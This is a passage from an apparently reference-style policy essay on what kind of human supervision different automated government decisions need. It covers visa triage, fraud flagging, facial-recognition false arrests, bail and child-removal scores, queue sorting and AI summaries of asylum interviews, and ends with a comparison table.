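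LOTI gives reasons to keep people involved even if they don't make decisions more accurate. Residents may prefer to deal with a person, and officers learn about their area by talking to them. LOTI adds that people can be held accountable for mistakes in a way that a language model can't, though it may be unfair to make front-line staff liable for checking AI. A council that keeps officers mainly for accountability could therefore be making them a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little control over.

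The most practical objection is that without reviewers, nobody may notice when a system breaks. Suppose a model refuses 5,000 claims a month, and a faulty update causes 400 wrongful refusals. A poor reviewer who notices only 5% of these errors will still see 20 with the same odd cause. That protects few claimants, but it gives her enough evidence to report a fault. Without a reviewer, the agency has to wait for complaints, and many false accusations can pile up in the meantime, as they did at Michigan's unemployment agency.

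Green agrees that governments should not simply let algorithms run without human oversight. But the 5% reviewer doesn't justify reviewing every case. If officials thoroughly checked a random 200 of the 5,000 refusals, they would expect to find 16 faulty ones, at a fraction of the cost. An agency that wants to dismiss its reviewers should have those checks running first.

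## Which types of public decision call for supervision, and of what kind?

A random check of 200 refusals a month can reveal a faulty model, but it comes too late for someone the police arrest tonight because of a false match. The right kind of supervision depends on the decision, and five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the law leave discretion? If it does, someone should consider the open question before the agency refuses, as with Daniel's "good cause".
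2. Is the outcome adverse? People who get what they asked for have nothing to contest.
3. Can the agency undo the harm in time? If it can, an appeal may be enough. Back payments do not return a lost home.
4. Does the reviewer know something the model doesn't, or can she find it out? If not, she is likely to add as many errors as she removes.
5. Is there time to review? An official with two minutes per file will mostly agree with the machine.

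The first three questions help determine how much a decision needs human supervision, and the last two whether supervision would help. Depending on the answers, an official might approve every case, approve only adverse decisions, monitor overall results or hear appeals. If the harm is serious and permanent, and the reviewer has neither extra knowledge nor time, none of these will help and the agency should not use the model.

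### Routine grants and refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) treats grants and refusals differently. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists tools that find routine applicants eligible for a visitor visa. An officer then checks whether anything bars the person from Canada, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers also handle every application the tools do not approve. IRCC uses the tools to approve straightforward cases, "never to automatically refuse applicants", according to its *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers.

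In some cases, a computer gives final approval for two kinds of travel authorisation, one of them a temporary measure for Ukrainians. It applies only rules that officers wrote. Where the rules come partly from data analysis, an officer makes the final decision. When Canadians sponsor a refugee privately, a tool can approve the sponsors, but an officer assesses the refugee.

Deciding who is eligible takes some judgment, but an applicant loses nothing when a machine finds her eligible. The state may lose something if it admits the wrong person, so somebody should monitor the overall results. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) compares its tools' results with applications that receive a full human review, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. This shows whether the tools agree with officers, but not whether the officers' decisions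 are correct.

An officer needs to approve a refusal because it may rest on a doubt that the applicant could settle with one document. The applicant also needs a right to appeal, although an appeal may come too late if, for example, she wanted to attend a wedding.

Under this arrangement, a tool that never refuses anyone can still influence refusals. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes a system introduced in 2018 that sorted applications into tiers, and suggests that an officer who knows an application's tier might be swayed by it. Officers who aren't shown the tier may still guess that a file reached them because the tool did not classify it as routine. In Daily Hive, the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo describes refusal reasons with the same timestamp as the application's processing, and doubts that anyone had reviewed the application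 properly. IRCC replied that AI makes no final decisions. The timestamp is weak evidence, since software might record both events when an officer closes the file. But refused applicants often can't find out whether a tool sorted their application, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald, so they can't easily check IRCC's answer.

### The harder cases left for officers

Another objection is that automated grants leave officers with only difficult cases. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications. Half are easy and take five minutes each, and the rest take 20 minutes each, so the work takes 125,000 minutes in total. A tool that approves the easy half saves 25,000 minutes. If the office keeps all its staff, they can spend 25 minutes on each hard case. But if a manager sees that officers now handle half as many cases and cuts the staff by half, the remaining officers will have only 12.5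 minutes for each case, which is less than the 20 minutes it needs.

The mix of cases also changes what officers expect. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants should be refused and nearly all of them are in the harder half. For an officer who sees only that half, the share of cases that should be refused rises from 20% to almost 40%, and she may start to look for reasons to refuse.

Britain tried something similar with people instead of software. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that staff borrowed from other departments processed straightforward claims and granted asylum to over 13,000 adults, which freed experienced officials for complex claims. But the Home Office gave up routine quality checks to clear the backlog. A later inspection found that decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable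 level", according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

The pressure to clear the backlog probably did more damage than the separation of easy and hard claims. An agency can reduce the risk by basing staff numbers on minutes of work and by also sending officers some easy cases. In the example, reviewing a random 5% of the easy applications would take officers about 21 hours. They would see a more normal mix of cases, and the agency would learn how often the tool approves the wrong people.

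### Selecting cases for investigation

Being selected by a fraud model can itself do harm, although agencies often say that the model only decides whom an official will look at. The person may have to wait for money or send private documents to a stranger, and the model may select the same groups over and over, as the British advances model did with older claimants.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in itself. The directive also covers systems that estimate the probability of fraud or use facial recognition to pick people for extra scrutiny.

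An agency has to choose whom to investigate, and without a model it would rely on tip-offs, hunches or chance. An official who approves flags one at a time can't see whether the model is unfair to a group, so the main form of supervision should be to monitor totals across cases and compare them with a randomly selected group.

The agency can also limit what happens to a flagged person before an official reviews the file. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the model flagged 6,700, of which 4,900 were honest. If an official spent five minutes on each flagged file before anyone stopped a payment or wrote to the claimant, the work would take about 560 hours. If she cleared half the honest claimants, she would spare 2,450 people a stopped payment or a letter, with about 14 minutes of work for each. An official should therefore approve a flag before it delays a payment, but she doesn't need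 anyone's approval to open the file.

IRCC's fraud tool looks for past cases in which officers confirmed attempted fraud, such as a forged document. IRCC's *Question Period Note* describes a two-step human check to guard against officers refusing an application simply because the tool flagged it. Confirmed fraud is a better basis for the tool than suspicion, but officers can confirm fraud only in applications they have investigated.

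### Identifying a suspect by facial recognition

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police took a blurry still from the shop's video and asked the Michigan State Police to search for the face. The search returned the photo from an expired driving licence belonging to Robert Williams, who was nowhere near the shop at the time of the theft. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes what the police did next.

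Police put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant, leaving out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

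The contractor, the detective and the magistrate could each have stopped this, but none of them had independent evidence. A face search picks out whoever looks most like the suspect, so someone who compares the same two pictures will often accept the match even when it is wrong.

Suppose a match has a 30% chance of being right. The contractor would pick the man in the photo 90% of the time if he were the thief and 80% of the time if he only looked like the thief. If she picks him, the chance rises to just 33%. Suppose instead that the police check payment records, which would place 60% of thieves at the shop but only 1% of innocent lookalikes. If the records place the man there, the chance rises from 30% to 96%.

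Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in a settlement, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. Before holding a lineup, police must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. A court can enforce the agreement for four years from June 2024.

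After the arrest, the police department had already introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs before a match could be used in an investigation, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. Like the EU's rule that two people must confirm a match, this policy adds reviewers but no new evidence, so the settlement's requirement for other evidence is more useful.

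American courts are starting to impose a similar limit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio over a cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he was not at the bank. The ruling only lets his lawsuit continue, and the detective he is suing may still win.

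According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy already treated matches only as leads, so a written rule may not be enough. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. She says she spent nearly six months in jail for bank thefts in a state she had never visited (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She also alleges in the lawsuit that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it (Attack of the Fanboy, *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). If this is true, people reviewed the match at both forces, but only West Fargo required more evidence.

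Clare Garvie, a policing expert quoted in the same article, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of arrests that followed a match, and some police avoid recording that they used a match.

Police should never arrest someone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone. An officer has to approve every use of a match and find evidence that doesn't come from the picture, and police should tell the magistrate in the warrant application how they found the suspect. They usually have time for this. Detroit police, for example, arrested Williams more than a year after the theft.

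### Restricting liberty and removing children

An agency can't safely automate favourable decisions and review only refusals when a favourable decision could hurt a third person. Releasing a defendant is good for him but may endanger his former partner. Closing a child-abuse report spares the parents an investigation but may leave a child with someone who beats her.

A judge or court should decide whether to jail someone or remove a child from their family, in every case and after hearing the people affected. These decisions involve wide discretion, and nobody can give back months spent in jail or a year of childhood. They would also fall into the upper levels of Canada's impact scale, where a person makes the final decision. The evidence on accuracy supports this less strongly. Most judges in one large city did worse than the bail tool they overrode, although call workers in Allegheny County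 caught many of their own tool's errors.

A court could still use a bail score, since the law requires it to predict what the defendant will do. The judge should record her own view before seeing the score, and the court should measure whether the score improves results. If the score makes no measurable difference, as in Wisconsin, the court has little reason to keep it.

Allegheny's placement score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. It may help a call worker decide whether to send an investigator, but citing it as a reason for removal would be circular. A court deciding whether to remove a child, or whether a defendant is guilty, should not use such a score at all, because the court has to establish what happened in the particular case.

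### Sorting documents and queues

Much of the work that agencies give to software involves no decisions about people. In England, a tool called Extract converts old planning documents and maps into usable data. Planning officers spend an estimated 250,000 hours a year checking these records by hand, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*. A misread boundary could affect a later decision, but planners can compare a sample of the output with the originals, and a homeowner who disputes a boundary can point to the old map.

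Three councils are testing a second tool, which sorts householders' applications, summarises them and gives the officer an initial assessment. The goal is to cut the average wait from eight weeks to four. An assessment goes well beyond sorting, and a qualified officer has to approve each one.

Sorting a queue by score is harmless only if officials eventually handle every case. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each week, officials can handle 900, and they always take the highest-scoring cases first. The 100 lowest-scoring cases each week may wait for ever, although nobody has refused them. An agency can prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every case, whatever its score, and having enough staff to meet it. Supervisors then need to monitor who waits longest instead of approving each case's position in the queue.

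Scarce money creates a similar problem. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software for distributing humanitarian aid that is allowed to queue applicants for human review but not to reject them. This works when everyone who qualifies receives the benefit, but if aid runs out halfway down the list, a low rank is a refusal. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%, but missed 53% of them. A proxy means test, which estimates poverty from facts about a household, would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the register it required.

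A ranking of this kind needs the same kind of supervision as a refusal. Officials can't interview everyone, but they can visit some low-ranked households, hear appeals, and set aside part of the budget for people whose appeals succeed.

### Summarising a file

An official may make every decision herself and still depend on a machine for what she knows about the case. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) covers pilots held in 2024, in which decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less with a summary, a 32% reduction, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49.

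Specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 users answered a survey about the remaining summaries, and about six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries did not show where in the transcript a fact came from.

The Home Office found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, but this finding covers only summaries that had passed the check. It doesn't show what happens when a bad summary reaches a caseworker. All caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. When the minister Alex Norris was asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate summaries from them, he said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

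Since then, specialists have checked a sample of 203 summaries and failed 22% of them. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of 56 summaries failed a second check. If the 203 summaries were chosen at random, they would give the failure rate to within about six percentage points. This weakens the objection from the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, that the sample is only about 0.3% of the estimated caseload. But the sample is too small to compare nationalities or languages.

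The 22% is not comparable with the pilot's 9%. A summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). Checkers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot fail a summary on its own.

When an AI tool summarises an asylum case, omissions are the hardest errors for a caseworker to notice. Johari (2026) argues that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account without showing where the summary differs from the original. The applicant could spot a missing fact, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses AI to summarise their cases.

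Reading the full transcript would protect applicants from omissions, but Illingworth argues that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes by reading less of it. They may also have saved time by rereading less, since users described the summary as a refresher. In a statement reported in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. The department could test this by planting summaries that omit a crucial fact in closed cases and counting how many caseworkers notice the omission.

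Asylum decisions need a person's judgment in every case, and a wrongful refusal can send someone back to danger. The Home Office could let a caseworker grant asylum after reading a machine-written summary of the transcript and checking the passages it relies on, but require her to read the whole transcript before refusing. This would still save some time, and she would find the fact that proves the applicant's case even if the summary omitted it. The summary would have to cite pages, and the applicant should be able to correct it. If caseworkers have no time to read transcripts, the Home Office should not give them summaries.

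### Six types of decision compared

The following table is this reference's own synthesis, with grants and refusals in separate rows. The law may require more supervision than the table suggests. Where the law does not require a review, an agency should still use the cost rule to check whether one is worthwhile.

| Type of decision | Does the law leave discretion? | Is it adverse? | Can the harm be undone in time? | Does the reviewer know more? | Is there time to review? | Supervision that fits |
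|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine grant | Sometimes | No | Little harm to the applicant | Rarely | Not for every case | Monitoring of totals |
| Refusal | Often | Yes | Not if she needs the money or permit now | Yes, if she can ask the applicant | Yes, if automated grants free up staff | Approval of adverse cases, and appeal to a person |
| Selection for investigation | Usually | Yes, if it delays a payment or intrudes | Usually, if payments continue | About the claimant, but not about group bias | A few minutes per flag | Monitoring of totals, and approval before a flag stops a payment |
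| Identifying a suspect by face | Yes | Yes | No | Only with evidence from outside the picture | Usually | Approval of every case, and no arrest on a match alone |
| Restricting liberty or removing a child | Yes | Yes, for one person or another | No | Sometimes, after a hearing | The court must make time | Approval of every case, and appeal; no use of the model to decide guilt or removal |
| Sorting documents and queues | Little | Only if people wait too long or miss out | Yes, with a maximum wait | Rarely | Not for every case | Monitoring of totals; appeal if a low rank means refusal |
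| Summarising a file for an official | Yes, in the decision it informs | Yes, if she refuses | Often not | Yes, if she reads the original | Only if the agency protects reading time | Approval of every case, with the original read before any refusal |
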